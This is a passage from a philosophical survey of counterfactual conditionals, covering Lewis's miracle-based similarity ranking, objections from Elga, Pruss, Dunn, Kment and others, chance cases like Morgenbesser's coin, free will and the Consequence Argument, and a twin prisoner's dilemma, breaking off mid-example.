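Pruss also constructs a case with a positive supposition. A steel ball has hung for months from a cable, one metre above a rubber pad. Several torches then cut the cable at once, and nothing could easily have cut it earlier. The ball falls and rebounds to 0.9 metres. Now suppose that at a certain moment during the fall the ball had been at rest at 0.8 metres, and had been no higher in the previous two seconds.

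An early miracle cannot easily bring this about. It would have to cut the cable ahead of time and then hold the ball in mid-air, or change how somebody hung the ball months before. A smaller miracle can do it if it comes late. At the moment of greatest compression, the pad holds about 90 per cent of the energy that the ball lost in its fall, and the other 10 per cent has gone into heat and vibrations. If we run this backwards, the pad, heat and vibrations together lift the ball to one metre. If we first remove 22 per cent of the pad's energy, the pad supplies only about 70 per cent of what is needed and the heat and vibrations supply 10 per cent, so the ball rises to 0.8 metres. In the ordinary direction of time, the ball starts its fall from 0.8 metres and a small miracle in the pad supplies the missing energy, after which everything is as it actually was.

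The calculation assumes that the heat and vibrations still contribute their share after the change, which is doubtful because such processes are fragile. Pruss replies that the ball would reach some height below one metre in any case, and that one can write the supposition to fit that height. This saves the example but makes the supposition artificial, since nobody would ask about that height without first working out the late miracle.

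Pruss thinks this artificiality explains why Lewis's ranking usually works. In everyday life, people ask what would have happened only when they can think of an earlier process that would have led to the event they suppose, such as Nixon changing his mind. They therefore tend to choose suppositions that a small early miracle can make true. The asymmetry between past and future would then come from people's choice of questions, which already reflects their belief that causes come before effects.

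This cannot be the whole explanation. A change of mind in Gretta's brain is as obvious an earlier process as one in Nixon's, yet the ranking still gives the wrong verdict about the egg. The verdict depends on whether a small late miracle is available as well. Elga's method works well for preventing an event, because almost any disturbance to the reversed process will do. It works much less well for producing a particular event, since a past in which eggs unrot is unlikely to include a president who presses a button. Lewis's verdict about Nixon may therefore stand, although Pruss warns that our failure to imagine a small late miracle is only weak evidence that there is none.

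### Bennett worlds and Popper's pond

Lewis had already dealt with a case of easy convergence. Bennett constructed a lawful world that w1 comes to match through one small miracle, now called a Bennett world. It obeys the same laws as ours, so the laws alone cannot make convergence difficult.

In his 1986 postscripts to the paper, Lewis replied that a world can have the same laws as ours without being like ours, because a world may also have asymmetries between past and future that are not part of its laws. He suggested that such asymmetries could make it hard to converge to a world like ours, while a Bennett world lacks them and is easy to converge to.

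This reply does not help with the egg. In Bennett's construction, another world comes to match a peculiar one. In Elga's, a peculiar world comes to match ours, which has a normal history and whatever asymmetries come with it. If Elga is right, those asymmetries do not prevent the two worlds from converging through a small miracle.

Lewis relied on an asymmetry, the great number of later traces an event leaves, and illustrated it with Popper's spreading waves. Popper's own example was a stone dropped into a pond. Dunn, in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences*, denies that a small piece of such a wave guarantees anything about its source, because a small patch of water could be disturbed with no wave around it. Deducing that there was a source also requires knowing what is happening everywhere else, so the only condition that guarantees the source is the complete state of the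 world. There is one such condition at each later time and one at each earlier time, so neither direction has more of them.

Pruss reaches a similar conclusion from the conservation of energy. Suppose a source releases a certain amount of energy as a wave, and divide the later wave into pieces. If one piece had carried less energy and the others had been the same, the source could not have released that amount. So even all the other pieces together do not guarantee that it did. This argument concerns only the amount released. Elga's goes further, because in his late-miracle world every trace of the cracking is present but the cracking never happened.

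Events still leave many later signs from which people can reasonably infer them, and Dunn accepts this as an asymmetry in what we can know. But Lewis's ranking depends only on violations of fundamental law and match in particular fact, so an asymmetry in good evidence does not make the late miracle any bigger.

### Counting higher-level laws

Lewis's response to Elga, which Dunn quotes, was that worlds that converge to ours contain "counter-entropic funny-business". He proposed that this funny business should count against similarity as miracles do, even though it breaks no law. His proposal gives the right result for the egg, but it leaves open what counts as funny business and how much weight it should have.

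Dunn's proposal is more definite. He adds a fourth priority, after the avoidance of small miracles, which is to avoid violating the laws of the special sciences. These are sciences other than fundamental physics, such as biology and economics, and he counts thermodynamics among them. In the late-miracle world, heat flows from the cooler kitchen into the warmer pan and egg, which violates the second law. If the two worlds are tied on the first three priorities, this violation makes the early-miracle world closer.

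However, they may not be tied. If Gretta lived early in the history of the universe, the late-miracle world would have the longer perfect match and would win before the new priority applied. Dunn treats this as a special case, but if the future is infinite, every egg comes early in the universe's history. He therefore changes the second priority too. The revised rule allows comparisons between two stretches of matching past, or between two of matching future, but a future match no longer beats a past match by being longer. The rule still treats past and future alike. It also still prefers later departures from actual history, which caused the trouble with Pollock's stolen coat.

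Dunn admits that nothing in the ordinary idea of similarity supports this change. He defends it by Lewis's own method of judging a ranking by the counterfactuals it makes true. The proposal also requires a theory of higher-level laws, which Lewis never provided. For Lewis, fundamental laws belong to the simplest and strongest description of the world that uses only perfectly natural properties, the basic respects in which things resemble each other. Very different arrangements of particles can have the same entropy, so entropy is not such a property, and the second law must count as a law on some other basis.

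### Starting from low entropy

Another approach drops the comparison of miracles and starts from a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. Boltzmann's reasoning shows that a half-melted ice cube will very probably be more melted later. Because the laws are time-reversible, the same reasoning implies something nobody believes, that the ice cube was very probably more melted earlier and so must have formed spontaneously in lukewarm water.

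Albert (*Time and Chance*, 2000) and Loewer avoid this conclusion by adding two assumptions to the dynamical laws. The first, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The second is a uniform probability distribution over the microstates that fit that macrostate. Together with the dynamical laws, these assumptions make it overwhelmingly likely that entropy has been rising ever since. Loewer treats both as laws.

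They also explain how there can be records. A footprint shows that someone walked on a beach only if the sand was smooth and damp beforehand. Albert calls this earlier state of the sand a ready condition, and he calls the low-entropy beginning "the mother of all ready conditions". Because of that beginning, the present macrostate is compatible with many more futures than pasts. For example, it might be compatible with both rain and no rain tomorrow, but include records of whether it rained yesterday.

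On accounts of this kind, one evaluates a counterfactual by the probability of its consequent, given its antecedent, the laws and the low-entropy beginning. Douglas Kutach defends a version on which one may assert "if A had happened, B would have happened" when that probability is high. Histories in which slime turns into a fried egg have almost no probability, so they don't affect what we should say about Gretta.

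These accounts are closer to the law-preserving view than to Lewis's, because every history that gets a probability obeys the dynamical laws, which rules out small miracles. Under determinism, a history in which Gretta puts the egg back must then differ microscopically from ours at every earlier time. The large-scale past stays much the same, to the extent that records fix it.

Pruss objects that anyone who requires a low-entropy beginning has assumed the asymmetry rather than explained it. Loewer answers that the Past Hypothesis describes one end of the universe's history without assuming that it is the earlier end. Calling that end "the past" is justified only if the hypothesis can explain the other differences between past and future, including records and the direction of causes. This reply is reasonable if the explanations succeed, but Pruss also has a narrower objection. It seems true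 that if the universe had begun with high entropy, it would have high entropy now. Kutach's rule cannot evaluate this claim, because it would need a probability conditional on the same beginning having both high and low entropy. Pruss grants that a theory of everyday counterfactuals can reasonably leave such cases out.

Dunn has further reservations:

- For Lewis, only regularities can be laws, and neither the Past Hypothesis nor the probability distribution is a regularity.
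- If low entropy is not a perfectly natural property, the Past Hypothesis cannot be a fundamental law in Lewis's sense.
- It is an article of faith that these few principles entail all the laws of the special sciences.
- On a natural extension of the account, counterfactuals are never simply true or false and only have probabilities.

The first two matter only to someone who wants to keep Lewis's theory of laws, but the last affects anyone who thinks it simply true that there would have been no cooked egg.

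### Putting the direction of time into the rule

Someone who wants the ordinary verdicts without any thermodynamics can go back to the rule that Lewis considered and set aside in 1979, which he called Analysis 1. It applies when the supposition A concerns a particular stretch of time. One considers every world that meets four conditions:

- A is true.
- The world is exactly like ours until a transition period that begins shortly before the time of A.
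- It obeys our laws at all times after the time of A.
- During the transition and the time of A, it differs from ours no more than it must for A to be true.

"If A, then C" is true exactly when C is true in all these worlds. The late-miracle world fails the second condition, however small its miracle is and however long its future matches ours.

Lewis set Analysis 1 aside because of its limits, and it also creates a problem for his theory of causation, which explains causes through counterfactuals. Under Analysis 1, causes come before their effects largely because of a stipulation about "if". Its last condition also still requires a judgment about which small differences matter.

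Those drawbacks are serious for a theory of time and causation, but they matter much less to someone who only wants to know what would have followed from a particular act. For Gretta, the rule gives the answer that Lewis's ranking was meant to give. Her past would have been the same until shortly before 8:00, a small miracle would have changed her mind, and there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05.

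## The coin toss: which facts after the act count

Analysis 1 keeps the past as it was and uses the laws to work out everything after the supposed event. That is enough to handle the example of Gretta's egg. But if some later events are a matter of chance, the laws do not determine what would have happened next, and people sometimes seem to decide by keeping a later fact as it actually was.

The standard example comes from Sidney Morgenbesser, and Michael Slote reported it in 1978. Someone offers you a bet that a coin will land heads, and you decline. The coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won.

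In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein describes a machine that makes the toss a matter of real chance. When Susan presses a button, the machine fires a single photon towards two slits. The coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right. Each outcome has a chance of one half, and even a complete description of the world beforehand would not settle which one occurs. Your decision about the bet has no influence on Susan or the photon.

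On Analysis 1, it is not true that you would have won, because the coin lands heads in some of the relevant worlds and tails in others. To get the answer most people give, we have to hold fixed that the coin landed heads, even though it landed after you chose.

### A coin and a hat

Tichý (1976), in *A Counterexample to the Stalnaker-Lewis Analysis of Counterfactuals*, describes a case where holding a later fact fixed gives the wrong answer. Jones always wears his hat in bad weather. In fine weather he wears it or leaves it on the peg at random. Today the weather is bad, so he is wearing it. If the weather had been fine, he might or might not have been wearing his hat, so it is wrong to say that he would have been.

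Tichý thought this refuted any account based on similarity. He argued that fine weather doesn't lead Jones to wear his hat or to leave it off, so a fine day with the hat on should be more like today than a fine day with the hat off. It would follow that if the weather were fine, Jones would be wearing his hat. If a defender of similarity says instead that the hat would be off, it becomes false that Jones might still be wearing it.

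A tie avoids both results. On the usual account, something might have happened if it happens in some of the closest worlds. So if Jones wears his hat in some of the closest worlds and not in others, he might have worn it and he might not have. To get this tie, Lewis has to give no weight to the fact that Jones wears his hat both in the actual world and in some fine-weather worlds. Fine weather changes the light and air around Jones, so those worlds match the actual world only approximately in that region. The likeness in the hat therefore falls under the fourth priority, which gives approximate match "little or no importance".

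But the coin may lie in a region of only approximate match. If you had accepted the bet, the sound of your voice would have moved the air around the machine slightly. If approximate match counts for nothing, worlds with heads and worlds with tails are tied, and it isn't true that you would have won. If it counts for a little, we get the expected answer about the coin but the wrong one about the hat. Lewis knew of both examples and wrote, "Different cases come out differently, and I would like to know why."

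Giving approximate match a little weight may not even help with the coin toss. In Loewenstein's version, a man called Lucky bets on tails, the coin lands heads, and he loses. Suppose he had bet on heads. If the coin still landed heads, the toss would match the actual one but Lucky would win. If it landed tails, the toss would differ but he would still lose. Jonathan Schaffer points out that either difference could have the larger consequences, depending on how we fill in the story. If Lucky's losing has large consequences, the worlds where the coin lands tails may be closer to the actual one.

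### Whether the coin is a problem for the 1979 ranking

Schwarz, in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that Lewis should never have taken the example as evidence about his 1979 priorities, because Lewis offered them only for deterministic worlds. Even if we apply them to a thoroughly indeterministic world, they already make the counterfactual true. There could be a world where a lawful chance event leads you to bet on heads and other chance events then remove every trace of the bet. From then on, that world would match ours perfectly without any miracle, and so much perfect match would put it among the closest worlds. It already matches ours when the coin lands, so the coin lands heads there too.

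That applies the ranking correctly, but it does little to explain why people believe they would have won. In the world it selects, nobody remembers the bet and nobody pays you. The same reasoning would also imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, everything would soon have been as it actually was. Schwarz doesn't recommend using the priorities this way. He concludes that the coin example gives no reason to count approximate match in deterministic worlds, so Lewis should have dropped the fourth priority.

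A commenter on the post thought there could be deterministic versions of the example, such as one in which you call the bet beside the spinning coin and your breath changes the air it passes through. Schwarz replied that if the small miracle that changes your bet makes no difference to how the toss comes out, the laws ensure that the coin still lands heads, and the ranking needs no fourth priority. If the miracle can turn heads into tails, the outcome depends on how you bet, and it is no longer plausible that the coin would have landed the same way.

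The reader answered that people make such remarks without thinking about the physics. After Germany beats England in a penalty shoot-out, someone may well say, "If I had bet on Germany, I would have won." This is good evidence of how people talk, but it doesn't show that they would stand by the remark after learning that a different bet could have changed the result.

### Facts with the same explanation

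Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, offers an answer to Lewis's question by comparing the bet with a case in which Bugsy owns two fair coin-tossing devices, uses device A, and gets heads. Most of the people Kment asked denied that device B would also have given heads, but most agreed that someone who declined a bet on heads would have won if they had accepted. In both cases, the shared outcome lies in a region of approximate match. The difference is that using device B would have changed what caused the outcome, and accepting the bet would not.

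He therefore proposes that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer if and only if it has the same explanation in both or no explanation in either.

In Morgenbesser's case, the coin lands heads because Susan pressed the button and the photon went left. The explanation is the same in a world where you bet and the coin lands heads, so the shared outcome counts. Worlds with heads are therefore closer than worlds with tails, so you would have won. The principle also deals with Schaffer's difficulty about Lucky, who actually loses because he bet on tails and the coin landed heads. If he had bet on heads and the coin had landed tails, he would have lost for a different reason, so the shared loss does not count.

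In Tichý's case, Jones is wearing his hat because the weather is bad. If he wore it on a fine day, he would have chosen to at random. Because the explanations differ, his wearing the hat in both the actual world and a fine-weather world doesn't make the two more similar. Fine-weather worlds where he wears it are therefore as close to the actual world as those where he doesn't.

Now suppose that anyone who accepts the bet has to press the button instead of Susan. If you had bet, a different press would have fired the photon. Even if the coin had still landed heads, that result would have had a different causal history. So the actual result gives no reason to prefer worlds with heads, and you might have won or lost. This seems right, because one result of a chancy process does not guarantee the same result from another run of it.

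The principle covers explanations in general because laws also explain events. Kment asks whether bodies would still have moved roughly as the law of gravitation describes if it had not been a law. Nobody he asked thought so, but Lewis's ranking implies that bodies would have moved that way, because it puts avoiding big miracles first. On the principle, bodies obey the law in our world because it is a law, and that explanation is lost if we suppose it is not one.

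This creates a difficulty for small miracles. Many philosophers think a generalisation with an exception cannot be a law. If so, a world with a small miracle lacks one of our laws, and everything this law explains in our world has a different explanation there. Even the shared past would then count for little towards similarity. Kment avoids this by allowing laws to have exceptions, so a world with a miracle can still have our laws. For readers who reject this, he suggests restricting the principle so that a difference in laws matters only when the supposition itself contradicts the law.

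He also admits that the principle is only approximate. Suppose Susie helped to set up a lottery ten years ago by making a call on one of two identical phones. If she had used the other phone, the causal history of today's draw would have been slightly different. Yet most people think the same ticket would still have won.

The problem remains if we require a match only in the causes that produced an event, and not in those that merely prevented interference. Suppose Nixon's missile system works by chance, so that after he presses the button the signal may either launch the missiles or die out. If it died out, life in London would continue, produced by the same causes as in the actual world. Under the weaker requirement, all this similarity would count, so it would be true that the signal would have died out if Nixon had pressed the button. But this is false, because the signal only might have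 died out. Kment leaves the right version of the principle for further work.

### Whether you would have won

The principle would also make Lewis's theory of causation circular, because the truth of counterfactuals would then depend on what causes what. Bennett, Schaffer and Dorothy Edgington also use causal independence or causal histories to get the expected answer about the coin. Loewenstein questions whether that answer is right.

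Arif Ahmed gives an argument for the ordinary answer. He claims that if something makes no difference to an event, the event would still have happened without it. Your declining the bet made no difference to the toss, so the coin would still have landed heads if you had bet. Loewenstein rejects Ahmed's general claim, arguing that if you had bet, the chancy toss would have taken place in another possible world, where nothing guarantees heads.

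She thinks the claim seems true because it holds under determinism and rarely causes trouble in everyday life. Suppose a basketball player makes a shot that, given exactly how he threw the ball, had a 99.9 per cent chance of going in. If some irrelevant detail had been different, he would almost certainly have made it anyway. We have little experience of events like the photon's path, where nothing anyone does affects the chances, so our intuitions about them may be unreliable.

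She also argues that causal independence gives a clearly wrong result when Lucky presses the button instead of Susan. Pressing the button causes the coin to land on one side or the other but has no influence on which side, so whether it lands heads rather than tails is causally independent of who presses the button. If we keep every fact that is independent in this way, we have to say that the coin would still have landed heads.

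Bennett can avoid this result by counting an outcome only when it comes from the same causal chain. Loewenstein considers this ad hoc, because the choice of chain doesn't affect the chances of heads and tails. Her objection would also apply to Kment's principle. But Lewis chose his ranking by asking which one fits the counterfactuals people accept, and those include the ones about the bet and the change of tosser. Her objection is strong only if she is right that people are mistaken about the bet.

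### Lawful coincidences

Chance can also remove the conflict between keeping the past and keeping the laws. If it is a matter of chance whether certain neurons fire, Nixon can press the button in a world with exactly our past and no miracle. Indeterminism does not guarantee this, because chance events may be rare. If the last chance event that could have led him to press the button happened centuries earlier, keeping the more recent past fixed still takes a miracle.

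The trouble is that after he presses the button, removing every trace of the press no longer takes a big miracle. The signal, the fingerprints and the light leaving the room might all change by chance in just the right way, restoring perfect match with our world without breaking any law. In *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, Williams (2007) gives the example of someone who walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. If lawful coincidences can restore perfect match, the original ranking implies that he would still have played football the next day if he had thrown himself over the cliff.

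Lewis replied in his 1986 postscripts that such a coincidence is a "quasi-miracle". It breaks no law, but chance events combine in a remarkable way to produce a pattern. His example is a monkey that hits keys at random and types a 950-page dissertation on anti-realism. Improbability alone does not make an outcome a quasi-miracle, because any exact sequence of heads and tails in ten million tosses is as improbable as heads every time, and most sequences are unremarkable. Lewis held that a quasi-miracle makes a world less similar to ours, much as a big miracle does. Worlds where chance removes every trace of Nixon pressing the button are therefore not among the closest.

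Williams discusses an objection by John Hawthorne. Suppose a monkey's brain is in a state that would give it a 20 per cent chance of typing a readable dissertation if it started typing. It would be wrong to say that the monkey would type junk. But it could type the dissertation in countless ways, with slightly different timings between keystrokes. Each exact way is very improbable and produces something remarkable. If every one of them is a quasi-miracle, all the worlds with a dissertation are further away than worlds with unremarkable junk. It would then be true that the monkey would type junk, even if the chance of a dissertation were close to 100 per cent.

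Lewis could say that the dissertation isn't remarkable in the relevant sense, because nobody who knew the state of the monkey's brain would find it surprising. Williams thinks this answers the example but undermines Lewis's hope of explaining counterfactuals without relying on others, because it explains what is remarkable by another counterfactual, about what well-informed people would find surprising.

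Even a clear account of remarkable coincidences would not resolve Kment's lottery box example. Inside the box, a random device sends a signal to device B or device C, and whichever receives it picks the winning ticket at random. The box's only links with the outside are the button that starts the draw and the display that shows the result. The signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins. There is no reason to think that 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C. But if C did pick 17, the world outside the box would match ours perfectly from then on. Lewis's second priority therefore favours that outcome, and the outcome is not a remarkable coincidence, so that can't count against it.

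On Kment's principle, that match doesn't count, because a different device would have picked the ticket. The principle also removes the advantage of worlds where chance hides the traces of Nixon's button press, since later events there have different explanations than in the actual world. But it doesn't make those worlds further away, so if there was some chance that every trace would disappear, then every trace might have disappeared, however unlikely that was. Kment accepts this consequence and says the same about a man who files his taxes on time with an office that occasionally fines people by mistake. The man might have been fined, so it isn't true that he would have escaped a fine.

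The same reasoning threatens many everyday counterfactuals. If quantum mechanics gives a dropped plate a tiny chance of flying off sideways, then a plate might have flown off sideways if it had been dropped, so it is not strictly true that it would have fallen to the floor. Lewis introduced quasi-miracles to save claims such as that the plate would have fallen. Without them, or some replacement, we can say only that it would very probably have fallen.

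## The raised hand: whether acting otherwise breaks a law

People deciding what to do assume they could do more than one thing. But if determinism is true, the laws and the remote past already settle which thing they will do. Lewis took up this conflict in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), using an act as ordinary as Dorr's blink. He did not raise his hand, but he claimed that he was able to, even supposing that determinism is true. On his own view of counterfactuals, though, a miracle would have occurred if he had raised it, so he seems to be claiming an ability to perform miracles.

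Lewis was a compatibilist, someone who holds that people can act freely even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. Lewis's paper replies to their best-known argument, Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument.

### The Consequence Argument

Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, gives a short version of the argument. Applied to Lewis's hand, it runs:

1. If determinism is true, the truth about the remote past and the laws together entail that Lewis did not raise his hand.
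2. Lewis was unable to make any truth about the past false.
3. Lewis was unable to make any law false.
4. So he was unable to make false anything that the past and the laws together entail, including that he did not raise his hand.
5. Acting freely requires being able to do otherwise.
6. So if determinism is true, Lewis did not act freely.

Dorr shows that the argument about the blink turns into this one if we replace "would still have been true if she had blinked" with "is something she has no choice about". But this argument's conclusion is much more plausible. Many philosophers believe that determinism would rule out free action, while nobody believes that the reader would have turned into a butterfly if she had blinked again.

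### Two kinds of ability

Lewis replied that the third premise is ambiguous, because there are two things it might deny. Beebee calls them strong and weak abilities:

- A strong ability is an ability to do something that would itself violate a law or would cause an event that violates one. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have a strong ability.
- A weak ability is an ability to do something such that, if one did it, some event would have violated a law, but neither the act nor any of its effects would have done so.

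Lewis claimed only a weak ability to raise his hand, and his ranking of worlds explains why. In the closest worlds where he raises it, as in Nixon's case, a few extra neurons fire just before the act. This small miracle is over before the arm moves and helps cause the raising of the hand, so it is neither the raising itself nor an effect of it.

If the third premise rules out only strong abilities, Lewis accepts it, but the fourth step does not follow, because raising his hand conflicts with the past and the laws together but with neither alone. If the premise also rules out weak abilities, the fourth step follows, but Lewis rejects the premise.

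Graham (2017), in *Thinking about Free Will*, defends this reply by asking what it takes to make something happen. I can break a window only if I can do something that would be or cause the breaking of the window. In the same sense, I can break a law only if I can do something that would be or cause a violation of it. Graham thinks we are confident that nobody can break the laws in this ordinary sense, but have no firm intuitions about the weaker one.

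### Whether the distinction answers the argument

Van Inwagen replied in 2004 with the example of the prophet Elijah, who is in Jerusalem now and will be in Babylon in ten minutes. Being in Babylon violates no law, but getting there so fast would plainly be a miracle. Van Inwagen therefore defined a miracle as an event inconsistent with the laws and the whole truth about the past taken together. By this definition, Lewis's raising his hand would be a miracle, so anyone who says he was able to raise it says he was able to perform a miracle.

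The example does show that we cannot always tell from an event alone whether it violates a law. Beebee makes the same point about arriving at the pub in ten minutes' time. In one world, she sits at her desk for nearly ten minutes, vanishes, and reappears in the pub doorway. In another, a small miracle after five minutes gives her a sudden desire for beer, and she walks there. Only the first arrival violates a law. She proposes that an event violates the laws if it conflicts with them given its circumstances. Elijah's arrival is then a violation, but raising a hand after the neurons have fired is not.

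*Are we free to work miracles?* (2023) argues that van Inwagen's definition is too broad. If the resurrection of Jesus violated the laws, everything after it is inconsistent with the laws and the earlier past, so painting Easter eggs would be a miracle too. Likewise, if Lewis had raised his hand, everything he did for the rest of the day would have been miraculous.

Beebee has a more troubling objection. Suppose she is bidding for a house at an auction, and a rival has just gone slightly above her limit. The hammer is about to fall, and she decides not to raise her hand. If she had decided to raise it, the decision itself might have been the miracle. But deciding is something she does, so her ability to decide differently would then be a strong ability, which Lewis said nobody has.

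Lewis cannot answer that the decision did not actually occur and so must follow an earlier miracle. The earlier miracle did not actually occur either, so by the same reasoning it would need another before it, and so on without end. He could say that the miracle might have happened in various ways, so it is not true that the miracle would have been the decision. But he admitted that in a world where processes happen in separate steps, one way might clearly take a smaller miracle than any other. Beebee argues that in some such world the miracle would be the decision.

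This does not save the Consequence Argument directly, because if people had strong abilities, the third premise would be false on either reading. But it does undermine Lewis's assurance that compatibilists need not credit anyone with the power to break laws. Beebee traces the problem to his view that laws merely summarise what happens, which makes it easy to accept weak abilities but hard to see why strong ones are impossible. If laws instead constrain what happens, strong abilities are impossible, but weak ones become doubtful too. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* (2018), she sides with him against van Inwagen's charge about miracles but still thinks he cannot exclude strong abilities. Her remedy is a broadly conditional account of ability. On the simplest such account, being able to do something means that one would do it if one chose to. Incompatibilists object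 that under determinism one may have been unable to choose it.

The distinction also does not prove that Lewis was able to raise his hand. If determinism and the miracle view are both true, having that ability is the same as having a weak ability, so anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. Lewis later outlined an account that might have filled the gap. In *Nihil Obstat*, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss the outline, which was found among his papers after he died in 2001. On this account, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it.

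The distinction is still enough to answer van Inwagen's argument. He needs the third premise to be true when read as denying weak abilities, but examples like the stone that flies faster than light support it only when read as denying strong ones.

Dorr gives incompatibilists a further reason for caution. He compares nine versions of their argument and thinks the strongest is about what would still have been true if a person had done any of the things she can do. Its premises are plausible for much the same reasons as those of the argument about the blink. At least one premise of the blink argument must be false, so the matching premise about ability loses much of its support. An incompatibilist might reply that ability has a special connection with laws, so that people can do only what the laws allow. Dorr thinks this might work against someone who, like Lewis, denies that the actual laws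 would still have held, but he sees less hope for a similar reply to someone who denies that the past would have been exactly the same.

### Acting so that the past would have been different

Defenders of the law-preserving view reject the second premise in the same way. On this view, Lewis was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the past would have been slightly different. It does not follow that he was able to change the past, because raising his hand would not have moved any particles a million years ago.

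This is easier to accept if the differences are microscopic. Lewis worried that in lawful worlds, small differences soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, later states vary continuously with earlier ones. So if the past is finite, we can keep a lawful world as close to ours as we like up to a given time by choosing a similar enough initial state.

The growth of small differences then helps, because it lets worlds that have been nearly alike until now soon differ greatly. Dorr expects that, for each number on a roulette wheel, the ball lands on it in some of the lawful worlds that stay very close to ours until the wheel is spun. He also expects that any medically possible pattern of firing in a brain could occur within seconds of a past almost exactly like ours. This relies on an unproved conjecture from statistical mechanics, although the success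 of that science supports it. There are exceptions, such as a comet hitting Washington yesterday, which would have required the comet's path to be very different for weeks or years, but raising a hand requires no such large difference in the past.

List (2022), in *Special-science counterfactuals*, tries to avoid choosing whether to hold the past or the laws fixed. He argues that a world can be deterministic in its physics but indeterministic in its psychology, because many physical states can realise the same psychological state. Lewis's beliefs and desires might then leave open whether he raises his hand, even though the particles in his brain do not. This suits counterfactuals about psychology, but it does not settle what the particles would have been doing if he had raised his hand.

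### The match and the transition period

The miracle view also lets the past vary a little, as the trip to Wimbledon required. Lewis's 1979 example was a match lying still at a certain time, a foot from the striking surface. If someone had struck it at that time, it would have moved towards the surface just beforehand instead of crossing the foot instantly. Lewis thought it could have done so in various ways, so there may be no truth about exactly how it would have moved.

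In *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, Tomkow and Vihvelin point out that this combines two different claims: that the past before the transition would have been exactly the same, and that the past during it would have been different, but not in any specific way. They accuse Lewis of conflating the two. He first says it is unclear whether yesterday would have been different if he were typing different words today. Soon afterwards, he treats it as absurd even to ask whether a past wrong would still have happened if he were acting differently now.

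They also ask how long the transition lasts. For John F. Kennedy to have run for a second term, he would have had to survive 1963, so the transition must begin before his assassination. For dinosaurs to rule the earth today, it would have to begin millions of years ago. Requiring the transition to be long enough to remove everything that would have been different if the supposition were true is circular, because it explains one counterfactual by means of others. Nelson Goodman identified this circle in 1947.

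This is a fair objection to Analysis 1, which says only that the transition begins shortly before the supposed event. Lewis's ranking gives an answer that is vague but not circular. The transition should start as late as it can without requiring a big miracle. In Beebee's example, it starts about five minutes before she reaches the pub, because if it started later, she would have to vanish from her desk. For a raised hand, a second or so may be enough.

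### Just before the act

For an act, part of the transition takes place in the agent's mind. Graham imagines that Alice has a button in front of her and muses about pressing it, but has no desire to and doesn't. She says that she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand, because otherwise she would have had no reason to. So she was able to do something, and if she had done it, the recent past would have been different. Graham reaches this conclusion without assuming determinism or supposing that Alice can alter what she wanted a moment ago.

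Van Inwagen would probably say that Alice was unable to press the button, since he thinks people are rarely able to act otherwise. Graham finds it more plausible that people keep an ability even when they have no desire to use it.

Someone in Alice's position, deciding whether to raise her hand at a meeting, can keep fixed who is in the room, what the chair asked, and what she thought about it a minute ago. But she cannot also keep fixed a settled intention to leave her hand down that lasts until the moment it rises. If her hand rose despite that intention, the movement would be a spasm rather than something she did.

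Her last thoughts would therefore have been different, perhaps because she felt a sudden wish to speak or gave more weight to a reason she had already considered. There may be no fact about which of these changes would have happened. She could not tell by introspection whether the change would have begun with a miracle or with microscopic differences in the past.

### Backward causation

Critics of the law-preserving view often object that it implies backward causation. List gives the example of choosing coffee over tea in the morning. On this view, if he had chosen tea, the initial conditions of the universe would have been slightly different. If an event causes whatever would have been different without it, his choice seems to have affected what happened before he was born.

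Dorr replies that Lewis cannot consistently raise this objection, because Lewis's own account already makes events in the transition period depend on later ones. If that kind of dependence is enough for backward causation, then Lewis's account also implies backward causation, even if only over a few seconds.

Lewis saw the danger and hoped to avoid it by keeping the transition indefinite. If there is no particular way the recent past would have been, there may be no particular earlier event for the act to have caused. Dorr doubts that the transition is always so indefinite. Suppose a bomb explodes and the flimsy building around it collapses. A small miracle just before the explosion could prevent both. Keeping the building standing after the explosion would take a bigger or earlier miracle. So it seems that if the building had not collapsed, the bomb would not have exploded, although the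 collapse did not cause the explosion. Dorr also sees no reason why defenders of the law-preserving view could not use Lewis's defence if it did work.

Avoiding backward dependence altogether requires keeping the past exactly the same until the moment of the act. Dorr was in his kitchen from eleven until one. With the past held fixed in this way, if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car, and would probably have crashed from surprise. One could add further miracles to remove his surprise and every other sign of the jump. But if someone had been filming in the kitchen, those miracles would have had to change the footage from 11:59, at noon, to show an empty room. What the film later shows of 11:59 would then depend on whether he left at noon, even though his staying did not cause it to show him there. So the extra miracles still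 leave counterfactual dependence without causation.

Dorr concludes that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation, whichever view of the laws is right. This does not rule out explaining causation through counterfactuals, since many recent theories use more complicated ones that hold other facts fixed.

The law-preserving view still implies that the past depends on the present all the way back to the beginning of the universe. Dorr finds this less worrying than the dependence during the short transition that everyone needs, because the early differences are only microscopic. On many theories, causes come before effects because of patterns among large-scale events, such as bombs exploding and buildings collapsing. If so, ordinary ideas of cause and effect may not apply to minute differences in the positions of particles long ago.

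## Two identical deciders: why the correlation fails in the closest world

If Alice had pressed her button, her last thoughts beforehand would have been different. When two people think very alike, it can seem that if one had chosen differently, the other would have had to as well. Philosophers often discuss this using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither acts selfishly than if both do.

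*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) presents the dilemma with money in place of prison sentences. Suppose the players are identical twins, Anna and Beth, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has a thousand dollars in front of her. She can defect by taking it or cooperate by leaving it, and if she cooperates, her sister receives a million dollars.

| | Beth cooperates | Beth defects |
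|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | Each gets $1,000,000 | Anna gets $0, Beth gets $1,001,000 |
| Anna defects | Anna gets $1,001,000, Beth gets $0 | Each gets $1,000 |

The twins nearly always make the same choices, and this time they both defect. Would Beth have cooperated if Anna had? If so, Anna would have received a million dollars by cooperating, and otherwise she would have received nothing.

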